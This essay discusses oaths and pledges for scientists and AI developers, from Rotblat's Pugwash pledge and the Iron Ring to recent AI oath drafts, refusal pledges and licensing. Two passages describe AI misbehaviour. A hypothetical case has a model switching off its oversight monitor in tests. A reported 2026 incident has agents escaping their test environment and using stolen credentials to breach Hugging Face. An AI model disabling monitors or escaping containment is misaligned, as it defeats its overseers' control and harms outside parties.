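# A Hippocratic oath for AI researchers: from Rotblat's pledge to tech oaths

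## The medical oath and Rotblat's pledge for scientists

A Hippocratic oath for AI researchers, modelled on the one associated with doctors, is a proposed promise by people who build artificial intelligence to use their skills for the good of humanity and refuse harmful work. Scientists have drafted similar oaths for their own profession since the atomic bombings of 1945. The best-known advocate was Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005), a physicist who worked on the bomb, left the project early and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Supporters accept the analogy with medicine but disagree about what would make the oath work. Some think a voluntary oath works through the conscience of the person who takes it. Others think signers must name the work they refuse, because a general promise to do good rules nothing out. Still others think an oath is binding only if people can lose a licence for breaking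 it or the law enforces it.

An *oath* is a solemn promise a person makes before witnesses about their future conduct, usually on entering a profession. A *pledge* is a signed promise with less ceremony, and most "oaths" for scientists are pledges by this definition. A *code of ethics* is a written list of duties that a professional body issues and that its members need not swear to. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principles of its code at its founding meeting in 1847. A *practice licence* is the state's permission to work in a profession, which the state can withdraw for misconduct.

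### What doctors swear

The Greek oath probably dates from the fourth century BC. Nobody knows who wrote it, and the US National Library of Medicine's *The Hippocratic Oath* links it more closely to Pythagoras's followers than to Hippocrates. The new physician calls on Apollo and other healing gods as witnesses, then swears to duties toward his teacher and his patients. In the translation on the University of Missouri–Kansas City's page *Hippocratic Oath*, he promises to hold his teacher as dear as his parents, support him in need, teach his sons without charge, and withhold the art from students who have not sworn. He also promises to enter patients' homes for the benefit of the sick, seduce nobody there, and keep their secrets. In the closing lines, which The ASCO Post's *Hippocratic Oath* prints, he asks for lasting respect if he keeps his word and calls down a curse on himself, the opposite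 fate, if he breaks it.

The Hippocratic oath does not contain the phrase "First, do no harm", although it has similar language. Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* traces the phrase to another Hippocratic work, *Of the Epidemics*. That work puts helping first. Bad Ancient's *Did Hippocrates write the Hippocratic Oath?* quotes its advice as "to help, or at least to do no harm". The order matters when applying the idea to science, because a scientist whose first rule was to avoid harm could follow it by discovering nothing, just as a physician could by treating nobody.

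The modern counterpart to the Hippocratic oath is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948), last revised in October 2017. It drops the older oath's gods and curse, and doctors now promise "solemnly, freely, and upon my honour". They promise to put the patient's health and well-being first, and to show gratitude to their teachers and now also to colleagues and students. The 2017 revision also added respect for the patient's autonomy, as Medical Dialogues' *2500 year old Hippocratic Oath Revised* (2017) notes. Doctors promise not to use their medical knowledge to violate human rights, "even under threat", a line that could go into a scientists' oath almost unchanged.

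Many doctors never say either text. Some medical schools use the Hippocratic oath, while others use a different pledge or none, according to Harvard Health. The oath is also not how doctors are held accountable for mistreating patients. In England, the General Medical Council can withdraw the licence of a doctor it finds guilty of misconduct. Rotblat's *Science and Human Values*, a speech from about 2003, presents this power as a possible model for science. HCPLive's *Revised Declaration of Geneva Could Replace Hippocratic Oath* reports that some countries outside the United States have put the Declaration into legally binding codes for physicians, but its legal force there comes from the codes. Anyone who proposes a Hippocratic oath for another profession is borrowing only the ceremony, and should also explain what would take the place of medicine's licensing and legal codes.

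### Oaths for scientists before Rotblat

In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the Columbia anthropologist Gene Weltfish proposed an oath for all scientists. In the text printed in Time, they pledge that what they know will serve "the good of humanity" and help to resist destructive forces, and that they will cooperate with scientists of any nationality, religion or colour. Weltfish didn't specify any work that signers would have to refuse, so a physicist who believed that an American bomb kept the peace could have signed in good conscience.

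The philosopher Karl Popper took up the idea in 1968 and kept closer to the Greek model. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, a survey of such proposals by one of the people behind the Buenos Aires Oath, describes the three parts of Popper's oath. Students of science would promise to add to knowledge through a relentless search for truth. They would respect their teachers and their tradition while remaining critical and avoiding intellectual arrogance. They would also answer to humanity for the consequences of their research, try to foresee unintended ones, and warn of misuse. Popper moved the search for truth ahead of respect for teachers, and he asked for more than good intentions, which later drafters often did not do.

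In 1970 the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz required the students in one of his courses to take an oath affirming that science should serve "the general enhancement of life" and should not cause harm to man. The chancellor formally reprimanded him for it, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*. The offence was making the oath compulsory, as few people could have objected to its wording.

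In Britain, the engineer Meredith Thring had been arguing for an oath since about 1970. The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* dates his first suggestion to 1971, while Lemarchand lists an engineers' oath of his from 1969. In 1987 the Institute for Social Inventions in London circulated a new version for scientists, engineers and executives. Its first 19 signatories included three Nobel laureates, John Kendrew, Abdus Salam and Maurice Wilkins. The text, which Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* reproduces, is plainly adapted from the Declaration of Geneva. In almost the same words as doctors, signers vow to practise "with conscience and dignity" and to let no considerations of nationality or politics come between their work and their duty. But the London version replaces "my patient" with humanity, the earth and all its species, and "present and future generations".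 Unlike a single patient, who can complain, sue or find another doctor, future generations have no such recourse, and their interests may conflict.

The Buenos Aires Oath of April 1988 came out of a symposium on scientists, peace and disarmament organised by physics students at the University of Buenos Aires. Lemarchand, who sat on the drafting committee, describes a split that has recurred in nearly every later attempt. Some members wanted an explicit promise to refuse any activity with military funding, while others feared that this would lead to discrimination and divide the scientific community. The compromise left the decision to individual conscience. Signers promise never to use their abilities merely for pay or prestige, or merely because employers or political leaders order it, but to act on their own judgement that the research is in the best interests of society and peace. Graduates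 swear the Spanish version aloud at a ceremony, which makes it a true oath, and anyone who breaks it is left to their own conscience. Victor Weisskopf, a veteran of the bomb project, added to his signed copy that he promised this only as far as he could judge.

The university approved the oath in March 1989 as one of several optional formulas at science graduations. Lemarchand reports that 70 to 80 per cent of new graduates at each ceremony have chosen it since, which is much wider use than most proposed oaths achieved. This shows that graduates will take an oath when a university offers one, but not how they acted afterwards.

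Lemarchand's survey lists about 90 proposals, from the Greek oath to 2009, and their cumulative number follows an S-shaped curve. New proposals came fastest around 1987, close to the 1986 peaks in the world's nuclear warheads (70,586) and military spending. Broadly, fear of the arms race probably drove scientists to write oaths, since so many of the texts mention weapons. But the timing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the list mixes medical oaths, engineers' creeds, codes of ethics and suggestions that never had a text, and two of the eight entries for 1987 come from the same author. Drafters also copied from one another, which would produce a cluster regardless of the number of warheads.

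### Rotblat's case

Rotblat came late to the idea of an oath for scientists. He first treated it as worth considering in 1988, by Lemarchand's account, and about 70 proposals existed by the time he presented his own to the World Conference on Science in Budapest in 1999. He brought a Nobel laureate's audience and an argument that went well beyond the ceremony of taking an oath.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up the attempt. After the war he helped found and then led the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

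In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) acknowledged that governments decided to use the bomb and to stockpile it, but he accused scientists on both sides of keeping the arms race going by proposing new warheads. He then read out a call by Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, for scientists in all countries to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. If every scientist obeyed it, Rotblat said, the arms race would be over. He warned that other research could do harm less visibly and that sponsors sometimes hid its purpose, so scientists needed to be watchful and ready to blow the whistle. He therefore proposed "a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which he thought would be most valuable to people starting a scientific career.

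In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) argued against the belief that science is neutral and that scientists bear no blame for its misuse. He conceded that this belief was perhaps tenable when decades passed between a discovery and its application, and different people did the two jobs. But now, he argued, the same people can apply a discovery immediately, and universities encourage this because it brings in money. He concluded that scientists who still say the public may do what it likes with their results are avoiding responsibility for the likely consequences, which he called immoral, not merely amoral.

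Rotblat drew on the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of Pugwash, to explain why scientists should carry more of this responsibility than other citizens. Atiyah compared making a discovery to having a child, since whoever creates something should care what becomes of it. He also argued that scientists understand the technical problems better than politicians do, can help solve them, can warn of dangers early, and belong to an international community that can take a global view. Scientists also have a self-interested reason, he added, because the public blames them for nuclear weapons and human cloning, and an angry public can cut funds or impose clumsy rules through its government. Rotblat concluded that scientists had better control themselves.

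In the other article, *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*, Rotblat (1999) presents restraint as the second-best remedy. He would have preferred faster progress in the social sciences, leading to a world in which nobody would dream of using such weapons. But that might take a very long time, and the weapons already existed. He argued that scientists should make a promise like the one doctors make, because the fate of humanity now lies in scientists' hands as a patient's life lies in a doctor's. Graduation was the natural moment because doctors swear when they qualify and young scientists have their careers ahead of them. He thought the ceremony would "at the least" have symbolic value and might make graduates think about wider issues.

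The analogy is weaker than Rotblat made it sound. A doctor decides how to treat a patient, but hardly any scientist alone decides the fate of humanity, which depends on a great many scientists together. Perhaps for this reason, he never asked for the oath alone. People remember him as the advocate of a voluntary oath, but he doubted that conscience would be enough. He called the teaching of the ethics of science at universities a precondition, and he wanted national academies to include ethical issues in their terms of reference. Under the academies, committees of eminent scientists would examine proposed research for harmful long-term effects, as hospital committees already do for research on patients. They would start with genetic engineering and use criteria that the academies had agreed internationally. By 2003 Rotblat was also asking for laws to protect whistle-blowers and suggesting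 that science should "perhaps" have something like the General Medical Council's power over licences.

### The word "intended"

The text Rotblat recommended came from Student Pugwash USA, the movement's American student branch. Signers promise to work for a better world in which people use science and technology responsibly. They also promise not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. They recognise individual responsibility as the first step towards peace.

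Only the promise about harm forbids anything, and what it forbids depends on the word "intended". A physicist who designs warheads to deter war can sign in good faith, believing that the purpose of the work is that nobody should ever use it. Rotblat, however, wrote that taking the pledge would not be compatible with careers related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, a critic, took it to mean that no signer could ever work for the army or in the defence industry. Because a supporter and an opponent found such different prohibitions in the same sentence, a signer in a hard case will get little help from it.

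The problem is worse for the environment, because environmental damage is nearly always a side effect that somebody either foresaw and accepted or failed to look for. A ban on intended harm does not cover such effects. Signers do promise to "consider" them, but they can do so and still go ahead.

Other drafters used different tests. In the European Physical Society's oath, which Rotblat quoted with approval, scientists promise to do nothing that is in their view "to the obvious detriment of the human race", and to try to stop developments if they later find that others are misusing their work. This covers effects as well as aims, but only when the scientist judges the harm to be obvious. A pledge against weapons of mass destruction, which UC Davis also reprints, extends to research that signers have "reason to believe" others will use for such weapons. This test is the narrowest in subject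 but the strictest of the three, since a colleague can point to the reasons and ask why the signer ignored them.

Graduates of any subject can take the graduation pledge, which Matt Nicodemus and J. Berman started at Humboldt State University in California in 1987. They promise to "explore and take into account" the social and environmental consequences of any job they consider, and to try to improve the organisations they work for. The pledge prohibits nothing, so a graduate can weigh the consequences of a job at a weapons laboratory and still accept it. But it has two advantages over the Student Pugwash text. It covers side effects, because it is about consequences, and it applies when graduates are choosing an employer. They make that choice themselves, whereas they seldom decide how their later discoveries are used.

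Thousands of students signed the Student Pugwash pledge in the 1990s and 2000s, but signing took only a few seconds, so the number is evidence of little more than goodwill. The British version drew fewer signatures, at least online, where the counter on British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* stood at 53. By 2022 the American group had relaunched its pledge and required much more work from signers, as Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* describes. Signers spend 8 to 10 hours studying ethical theory and the Pugwash approach, and also do reading of their own choice. They then submit an essay of 1,000 to 2,000 words, or a comparable project, on how they will apply what they have learned. Assessors may award honours, accept the work or send it back for revision, and the organisers may ask a year later whether the pledge has changed anything.

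This answers the complaint that signing is easy, but it doesn't make the pledge less vague and may make it vaguer. Signers can now edit the text to suit their field, and they define for themselves what counts as ethical. The assessors judge the quality of a signer's commitment, not the conclusions, so our warhead designer could presumably pass with a careful essay on deterrence.

### Objections in principle

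Wolpert replied to Rotblat in 2002 that scientific knowledge is morally neutral. He argued that if genes influence behaviour, that is how the world is, and ethics comes in only when somebody makes a product. Rotblat's point about the vanishing gap between research and application partly answers this. A fact may be neutral even though the decision to look for it, with a particular sponsor and a likely use in view, is not. Wolpert's argument also exempts only pure research. People who design weapons or genetically modified crops are making products, so by his reasoning ethics applies to them.

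He also argued that nobody can predict what research will find or what others will do with it, and gave cloning as an example. In the 1960s, biologists wanted to know whether genes were lost or permanently switched off as an embryo grew, so they put nuclei from the cells of developing and adult frogs into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. Some of the eggs developed, and the resulting frogs were clones, though cloning was not the purpose of the experiment. The example is a good one, and no sensible oath would have stopped that work. But the Student Pugwash signer promises to think and to avoid harmful purposes, and neither promise requires predicting the next thirty years. Uses also become easier to foresee as they come closer, so someone who later sets out to clone a human being can't claim to be as uncertain about the uses of the work as biologists were in 1960.

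Wolpert's democratic objection is harder to answer. He denied that scientists, or any other experts, should settle ethical questions for the public. He thought their duty was to publish what they know and its possible applications, and that elected representatives should decide on its use. A defender of the oath can reply that a scientist who refuses a job decides nothing for anyone else, since the government can hire another, but this reply gets weaker as more people refuse, and Rotblat wanted everyone to refuse. If all scientists had obeyed Bethe's call, no government could have built a new warhead, whatever its voters wanted. Rotblat also said outright that control by scientists was better than control by elected governments. Wolpert's objection seems right against that claim. The oath is easier to defend on the grounds that individuals have a right to withhold their own labour.

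One objection to such pledges is that if Western scientists had refused on principle to build an atomic bomb, Germany might have built one and won the war. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because of this danger and left when it had passed. His example suggests that responsibility means checking whether the justification for the work still holds. He later read a different duty into the pledge. If signing it rules out a career in nuclear weapons, it would have ruled out his own wartime work too. The objection is therefore strong against promises never to take part, but much weaker against promises to keep one's reasons under review. A partial boycott makes the problem worse, because a promise that only scrupulous people keep leaves the work to everyone else. Bethe recognised this when he appealed to scientists "in all countries", but his appeal did not solve it.

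Other objections are to oaths themselves. In September 2000 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a meeting on whether scientists and engineers should have one. American academics had grounds for suspicion because, early in the Cold War, universities had demanded loyalty oaths from their staff and dismissed people who refused. Schwartz's class shows that a well-meaning teacher can misuse an oath in the same way. The reply is to keep the oath voluntary, as Rotblat proposed. The scientists' oath is voluntary in Buenos Aires, where a fifth or more of the graduates decline it. Even then, some pressure remains when most of the class is standing up to swear.

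A related fear is that oaths will suppress valuable research. Rotblat took this seriously, recalling regimes that had tried to control thought, but answered that preventing grave dangers should have priority even if science temporarily lost some freedom. The fear seems to apply more to his review committees than to his oath, because a committee with power over funding can stop a line of work for everyone, while a signer withdraws only their own labor.

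Scientists have also never agreed on what an oath should contain. The Buenos Aires drafters could not agree about military funding. When Argentina's astronomers asked the International Astronomical Union to invite universities to consider a similar voluntary promise, its general secretary urged them to withdraw the motion, fearing a divided vote. Participants at a 1990 United Nations conference in Japan found it hard to balance scientific freedom against social responsibility. Lemarchand replies that such debates dwell on wording and miss the point, which is that young scientists should stop at some point in their lives and think about what their work is for. That may be the best reply available, but if the wording hardly matters, then neither does the promise, and a good seminar might prompt the same reflection as the ceremony.

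## Oaths and refusal pledges for engineers and AI developers

Engineers have had an oath for a century, and it has reached far more people than the pledge Rotblat recommended. More than half a million have taken the Obligation, the promise at the centre of a Canadian ceremony called the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer* traces the idea to the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 76 people. In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor, proposed that graduates commit to high ethical standards, and in 1923 he asked Rudyard Kipling to write the words. Six engineers took the Obligation at the first ceremony, in Montreal in April 1925.

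### The Iron Ring

Kipling's text, reprinted in EGM Heritage's *Iron Ring Ceremony*, is mostly about the quality of work. Engineers promised on their "Honour and Cold Iron" never to let "Bad Workmanship or Faulty Material" pass in their own works. They also promised to give their time, thought and care, and to resist professional jealousy. They asked pardon in advance for their "assured failures", trusting that when tempted they would remember the promise and the people who had heard it. Few oaths explain so openly how they are meant to affect the conscience. EGM Heritage calls the Obligation a solemn expression of intent and says it is not an oath, but it functions as one because engineers speak it before witnesses as they enter the profession.

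In 2022 a group that included engineers, students and some of the wardens who run the ceremony asked the Corporation to update the wording, with the support of Engineers Canada, the national organisation of the engineering regulators. The Corporation adopted a new version in late 2024 and began using it in 2025. *The Calling of an Engineer* (Laughton, 2026), a briefing for students in Ottawa, gives the current text. Engineers now speak before their "mentors" and "peers" instead of their "betters" and "equals", and most of the promises remain, in plainer English. Kipling's engineers swore not to be "privy to" the passing of faulty material, while today's swear not to "participate in" it. This change may matter because "privy to" covers knowing about it and keeping quiet. Engineers still promise not to "tolerate" it, though, so keeping quiet probably still breaks the oath.

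Each engineer receives a rough, faceted ring, originally of iron and now usually of stainless steel, and wears it on the little finger of the working hand as a reminder of the promise. The ring has no legal effect. Laughton lists the belief that engineers need it to practise among the common myths, and *What is the Corporation of the Seven Wardens Inc* explains that the provinces and territories regulate the profession. Because Canada has both an oath and a licensing system, nobody can credit the ring alone with the profession's good conduct.

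Copyright helped keep the Canadian ceremony from spreading south, so American engineers founded their own Order of the Engineer. It held its first ceremony at Cleveland State University on 4 June 1970, according to the Order's *Our History*. Members pledge to serve humanity and to take part in "none but honest enterprises", according to Herff College of Engineering's *Order of the Engineer*. They also receive a stainless steel ring. Like the Canadian ceremony, the American one grants no licence to practise. The Order holds no meetings and collects no dues, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Order of the Engineer FAQ* describes the promise as engineers' "contract with themselves". The American wording is harder to apply than the Canadian, because a second engineer can inspect a weld and find it faulty, but two engineers may never agree on whether an enterprise is honest.

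### The case for an AI oath and the early drafts

Advocates want a similar promise from AI developers, meaning anyone who researches, builds or deploys AI systems. One reason is that AI researchers need no licence to practise and may never meet the people their work affects most, as Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, told D’Agostino (2022) in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*. Another is that a professional ethos ties people to something outside their employer, as Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor who wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession, told Gosier (2026) in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*. Drake (2026), an Oxford chaplain and researcher, adds in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* that most people in AI run neither a company nor a government but still make moral decisions in their daily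 work. Drake hopes an oath would help them build an ethos from the bottom up.

D'Agostino also found sceptics. John Nosta, a member of Google's health advisory board, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution, and pointed out that society manages fire with legislation and insurance. The computer scientist Daniel Roy called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. Roy is right that the two fields differ, since AI developers work in everything from farming to finance and have no shared training or patient. But Drake's argument that people who make moral decisions at work could use some guidance doesn't depend on the analogy.

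Oaths for programmers predate the current AI boom. In 2004 Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, adapted a nurses' pledge for programmers, who would promise first "to do no harm to the software entrusted to me", when the promise should protect people. In 2018 Microsoft's book *The Future Computed* suggested a Hippocratic oath for coders, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote one. *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2020) reprints both texts. Etzioni argued that the builders of AI software now share the burden over life and death that doctors used to carry. His signers promise to put human concerns above technological ones, respect privacy, and consider whether their work perpetuates historical biases. In two places they also make promises on the software's behalf, for instance that "my AI" will seek to collaborate with people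 and not supplant them, which a developer can aim for but cannot guarantee.

Weaver, a lawyer, made a different mistake in his ten-part oath, which would have developers promise to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain any particular output. Nobody who builds large neural networks can do that, so honest developers would have to refuse the oath, and the rest would break it immediately. He also suggested putting the text into employee handbooks, which would make it contractually binding. But the contract would be with the employer, who is the party most likely to ask for a breach and could choose not to enforce it.

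In August 2019 the British mathematician Hannah Fry called for mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields to take an oath. Later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had seen the idea discussed on Facebook, wrote his own instead. *A nerdocratic oath* lists ten promises. The first is never to let anyone make him a cog, or to excuse something horrible because a supervisor ordered it. Hardly any other draft tells signers what to do when they are overruled, but Aaronson's fourth promise is to "make a stink, resign, leak to the press, sabotage" before going along quietly with decisions that offend his values.

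One of Aaronson's readers, who had been the sole earner in a family, recalled how scarce technology jobs were in Santa Clara County in 2002 and said that the fourth promise did not allow for people who would lose their homes. Another asked what would happen if a signer's values were awful. Aaronson conceded that a general oath could not spell out the right values without taking sides on divisive questions, and could at best prescribe checks on one's own consistency. A third reader argued that the worst harms of technology are unforeseen side effects of projects that looked purely good, so an oath against obvious evil mostly distracts people.

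### Three recent texts

The most detailed of the recent drafts, and the only one with a penalty, comes from Gams (2025), in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers*. Matjaž Gams, of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, wrote it for every field of research, with AI as one case among many. Signers make seven promises:

1. to create knowledge that benefits humanity;
2. to evaluate the impact of their work on society and minimise harm;
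3. to respect established science and correct their own errors;
4. to pursue the truth and share it openly;
5. to keep high ethical and professional standards;
6. to support only researchers who follow the oath, and to insist on removing the others from scientific ranks;
7. to teach, mentor and engage the public.

Gams contrasts his text with vague codes, but its specifics are mostly in his commentary. There he rules out fully autonomous weapons for use on humans and giving AI a decisive role in the use of nuclear bombs. He accepts other military work unless the harm clearly outweighs the benefit. He also thinks conscientious researchers should refuse to work on social networks or commercial AI programs that risk harming users. Read strictly, this would rule out much of the industry's work.

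The sixth promise is the troubling one because it sets a severe penalty, in extreme cases removal from all positions, without a tribunal, a standard of proof or an appeal. The accompanying examples add to the concern. They mostly involve public controversy, such as how scientists should talk about sex and gender or a magazine editor who ridiculed voters after an American election, and have little to do with dangerous products. American academics who remember the loyalty oaths of the early Cold War would recognise the danger that a penalty applied informally by colleagues will fall most easily on people with unpopular opinions.

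In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that AI could evolve beyond human control. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea at her son's white coat ceremony, where parents who were doctors recited the physicians' oath with their children. Most of her nine promises are aspirations, such as using one's skills to improve human life, but two prohibit signers from building systems "designed to deceive, manipulate, or misrepresent reality" and creating tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed".

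The ban on deception depends on what a system is designed for, so it has the same weakness as the word "intended" in the Student Pugwash pledge. The ban on uncontrollable tools avoids this weakness because it depends on a tool's properties rather than anyone's intentions, but it may be too strong. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, so a strict signer could never help release any open model. Suskind offers the text as a starting place for people who know the field better, and they would have to settle this clause.

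The Oxford Oath has had the most people working on it. A group of Christian academics at the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) took up the idea after engineers in the industry showed interest. OCTAI's *Methodology* describes a year of round-table conversations among scientists, engineers, philosophers and theologians, followed by discussions with people in industry. In the public draft, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, signers swear before witnesses, either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their conscience. They promise humility, restraint and truthfulness, and commit to making their work "governable and an enabler of proper human judgement", but they do not promise to refuse anything.

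Nobody has yet formally sworn the oath, as far as the project's published progress shows. In June 2026 Drake, who works on the draft, said the group would reflect for some months before forming a fellowship of people who had professed the oath, because an oath ought to last. In the meantime, supporters can sign a companion letter without committing to the oath. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* reports 97 confirmed signatories.

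| Text | Who swears | Whom it protects | What it forbids outright | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gams | Researchers and developers in all fields | Humanity, and scientists who keep the oath | Dismissing well-founded facts; in the commentary, fully autonomous weapons used on humans and a decisive role for AI in using nuclear bombs | Colleagues withdraw support and press for removal |
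| Suskind | AI engineers | People and the planet | Tools beyond oversight, control or reversal; systems designed to deceive | Nothing stated |
| OCTAI | AI practitioners, religious or not | Humanity and the natural world | Nothing | Nothing stated |

### A model that failed its tests

Suppose a company's new model has failed internal tests of whether it stays under human oversight, for example by switching off a monitor in a few of a thousand trials. A manager thinks the tests are too strict, a competitor is about to launch, and an engineer is ordered to help release the model anyway.

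An engineer ordered to release a model that switches off its monitor could do so without breaking the Student Pugwash pledge. Nobody at the company intends harm, and the engineer can keep the promise to consider the ethical implications by reflecting briefly before the launch. The order is harder to reconcile with the Oxford draft, since such a model is hardly governable. But the engineer has promised only to make the work governable, and could reasonably conclude that this means fixing the fault after release. The companion letter refers to using wisdom in "giving voice to conscience" and acknowledges that some people have more freedom to speak out than others. That is humane, but an engineer could satisfy it by objecting once and then doing as the manager asked.

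Gams's oath comes closer to requiring refusal. In his commentary, he calls precautions against an AI system "going astray" a must, and releasing a model after failed tests looks like the opposite of a precaution. But signers promise only to strive to minimise potential harm. Suskind's engineer has the most relevant rule but could still avoid it, because failing some oversight tests does not prove that the model "cannot" be overseen, and because somebody else created the tool the engineer is releasing. Her promise to favour human agency when uncertain about harm would be a reason to refuse.

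The century-old Canadian Obligation may give the clearest answer. If the tests set the standard, a model that failed them is faulty material, and an engineer who has promised not to pass faulty material can't sign off on it. But the manager in this case can dispute the test, whereas bridge builders have agreed standards for steel. A promise never to help release a model that has failed its developer's own oversight tests would remove that doubt. It would also give companies a reason to write easier tests, so its drafters would need to say who sets them.

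### Naming the work

Critics of general oaths conclude that people should name the work they promise not to do. A *refusal pledge* is a public promise by many people not to do one specific kind of work. Signers don't have to agree on what is good for humanity, and colleagues can see whether they have kept their word. If enough skilled people sign, the work may also become slower or more expensive, which no private resolution can achieve.

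In the 1980s, thousands of scientists and engineers pledged not to seek or accept funding to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, according to *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). The paper cites a Washington Post headline of May 1986 that gave the number as 6,500. The pledge was well worded, because grants are a matter of record and the promise not to "seek" funding ruled out the excuse of having only applied.

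The government still continued the programme into the 1990s. University researchers could withhold their own labour, but weapons laboratories and defence contractors had their own staff. Mian and colleagues, themselves arms-control advocates, credit scientists with a part in the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In both cases the scientists succeeded by informing the public and persuading Congress. This suggests that the boycott's value lay more in publicity than in any shortage of physicists, since a mass refusal by experts also informs the public.

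The Never Again pledge of December 2016 responded to talk of a registry of Muslims after Donald Trump's first election. About 2,800 people working in American technology companies and organisations refused to help build databases that would let the United States government target individuals by race, religion or national origin. If their employers misused data in this way, they pledged to try first to correct the problem with colleagues and managers, then to speak out publicly, and finally to resign if the company forced them to take part. This sequence is the pledge's best feature, because it covers what signers should do when a manager rejects their objections. The administration did not create the registry, so the signers' commitment to resign was never tested.

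The lethal autonomous weapons pledge, which the Future of Life Institute launched in 2018, is the largest AI pledge described here. Signers promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and kill people without human control. They also call on governments to ensure that machines never make the decision to take a human life. D'Agostino reports that 274 companies and organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed by June 2022. The total is weaker evidence of refusal than it looks, because the individuals include policymakers and others whom no arms manufacturer would have asked to build such a weapon. Signatures from a few hundred specialists in drone guidance would be stronger evidence.

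Refusal inside a single company has had more visible results, though they did not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that included a commitment not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that commitment. Any employee who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge was still personally bound by it, but could no longer cite a company rule that supported it.

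### Leaving or staying

A person can also refuse to work for a company at all. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the laboratories that build the most advanced models. The usual reply is that people who leave lose their influence, that their replacements may be less careful, and that there may be nobody left to object the next time a model fails its tests.

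This is the problem of the partial boycott again, and Rotblat's career supports both sides. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without him, but much of his authority in the following decades came from having left. Influence inside a company is also easy to overestimate, particularly for someone on its payroll. A safety researcher who can block a release has a much better reason to stay than one whose objections are only recorded.

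Sharma would prefer engineers not to face this choice. She told Gosier that engineers in an organised profession could dissent from an order without resigning, by citing standards their employer did not write, and that a professional association would protect them. Aaronson's reader with a family to support would have welcomed that protection. AI developers have no such association yet, so those who object must rely on their savings, their colleagues and whatever protection the law gives whistle-blowers.

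Developers who stay to keep their influence could still borrow from the Never Again signers and tell their colleagues in advance which orders they would refuse and what they would do if management insisted. Without such a commitment, they can use the hope of doing more good next time to justify staying through any decision.

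## Giving a promise legal force through professional and software licences

An engineer who has told colleagues which orders they will refuse can still lose their job for refusing. Some writers therefore want to give such promises legal force. Most of them favour a practice licence, which would make AI development a profession that can expel its members, as medicine can. A smaller group, mostly programmers, relies on copyright through a *use licence*, which lets people copy software or a model only if they avoid certain uses. It therefore binds the people who receive the work rather than those who make it.

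### What medicine has and AI development lacks

By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to those of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against being reassured by this similarity. He argued that principles work in medicine because the profession also has common aims and fiduciary duties, a long history with shared norms, proven ways to put principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability, all of which AI development lacked.

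A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own, as a doctor must for a patient. Mittelstadt pointed out that AI developers have no patient and work for companies, where the main fiduciary duties are owed to shareholders. The people a system affects may want different things from those who pay for it. This is still true in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

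Staff are also still under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) attributes the warning and the reply to a letter by twenty Democratic members of Congress, who cited The New York Times.

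Mittelstadt's point about history is now only partly true. Medicine worked out its duties over centuries, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers came from many disciplines and had no comparable turning point. Since Mittelstadt wrote, safety researchers have developed some norms, such as having outside evaluators examine the most capable models, but these belong to one specialty, and a company can override them. The Hugging Face breach may become the field's formative scandal. So far the heads of AI companies have signed a self-policing agreement with the White House, as Gosier notes, which falls well short of a professional ethic.

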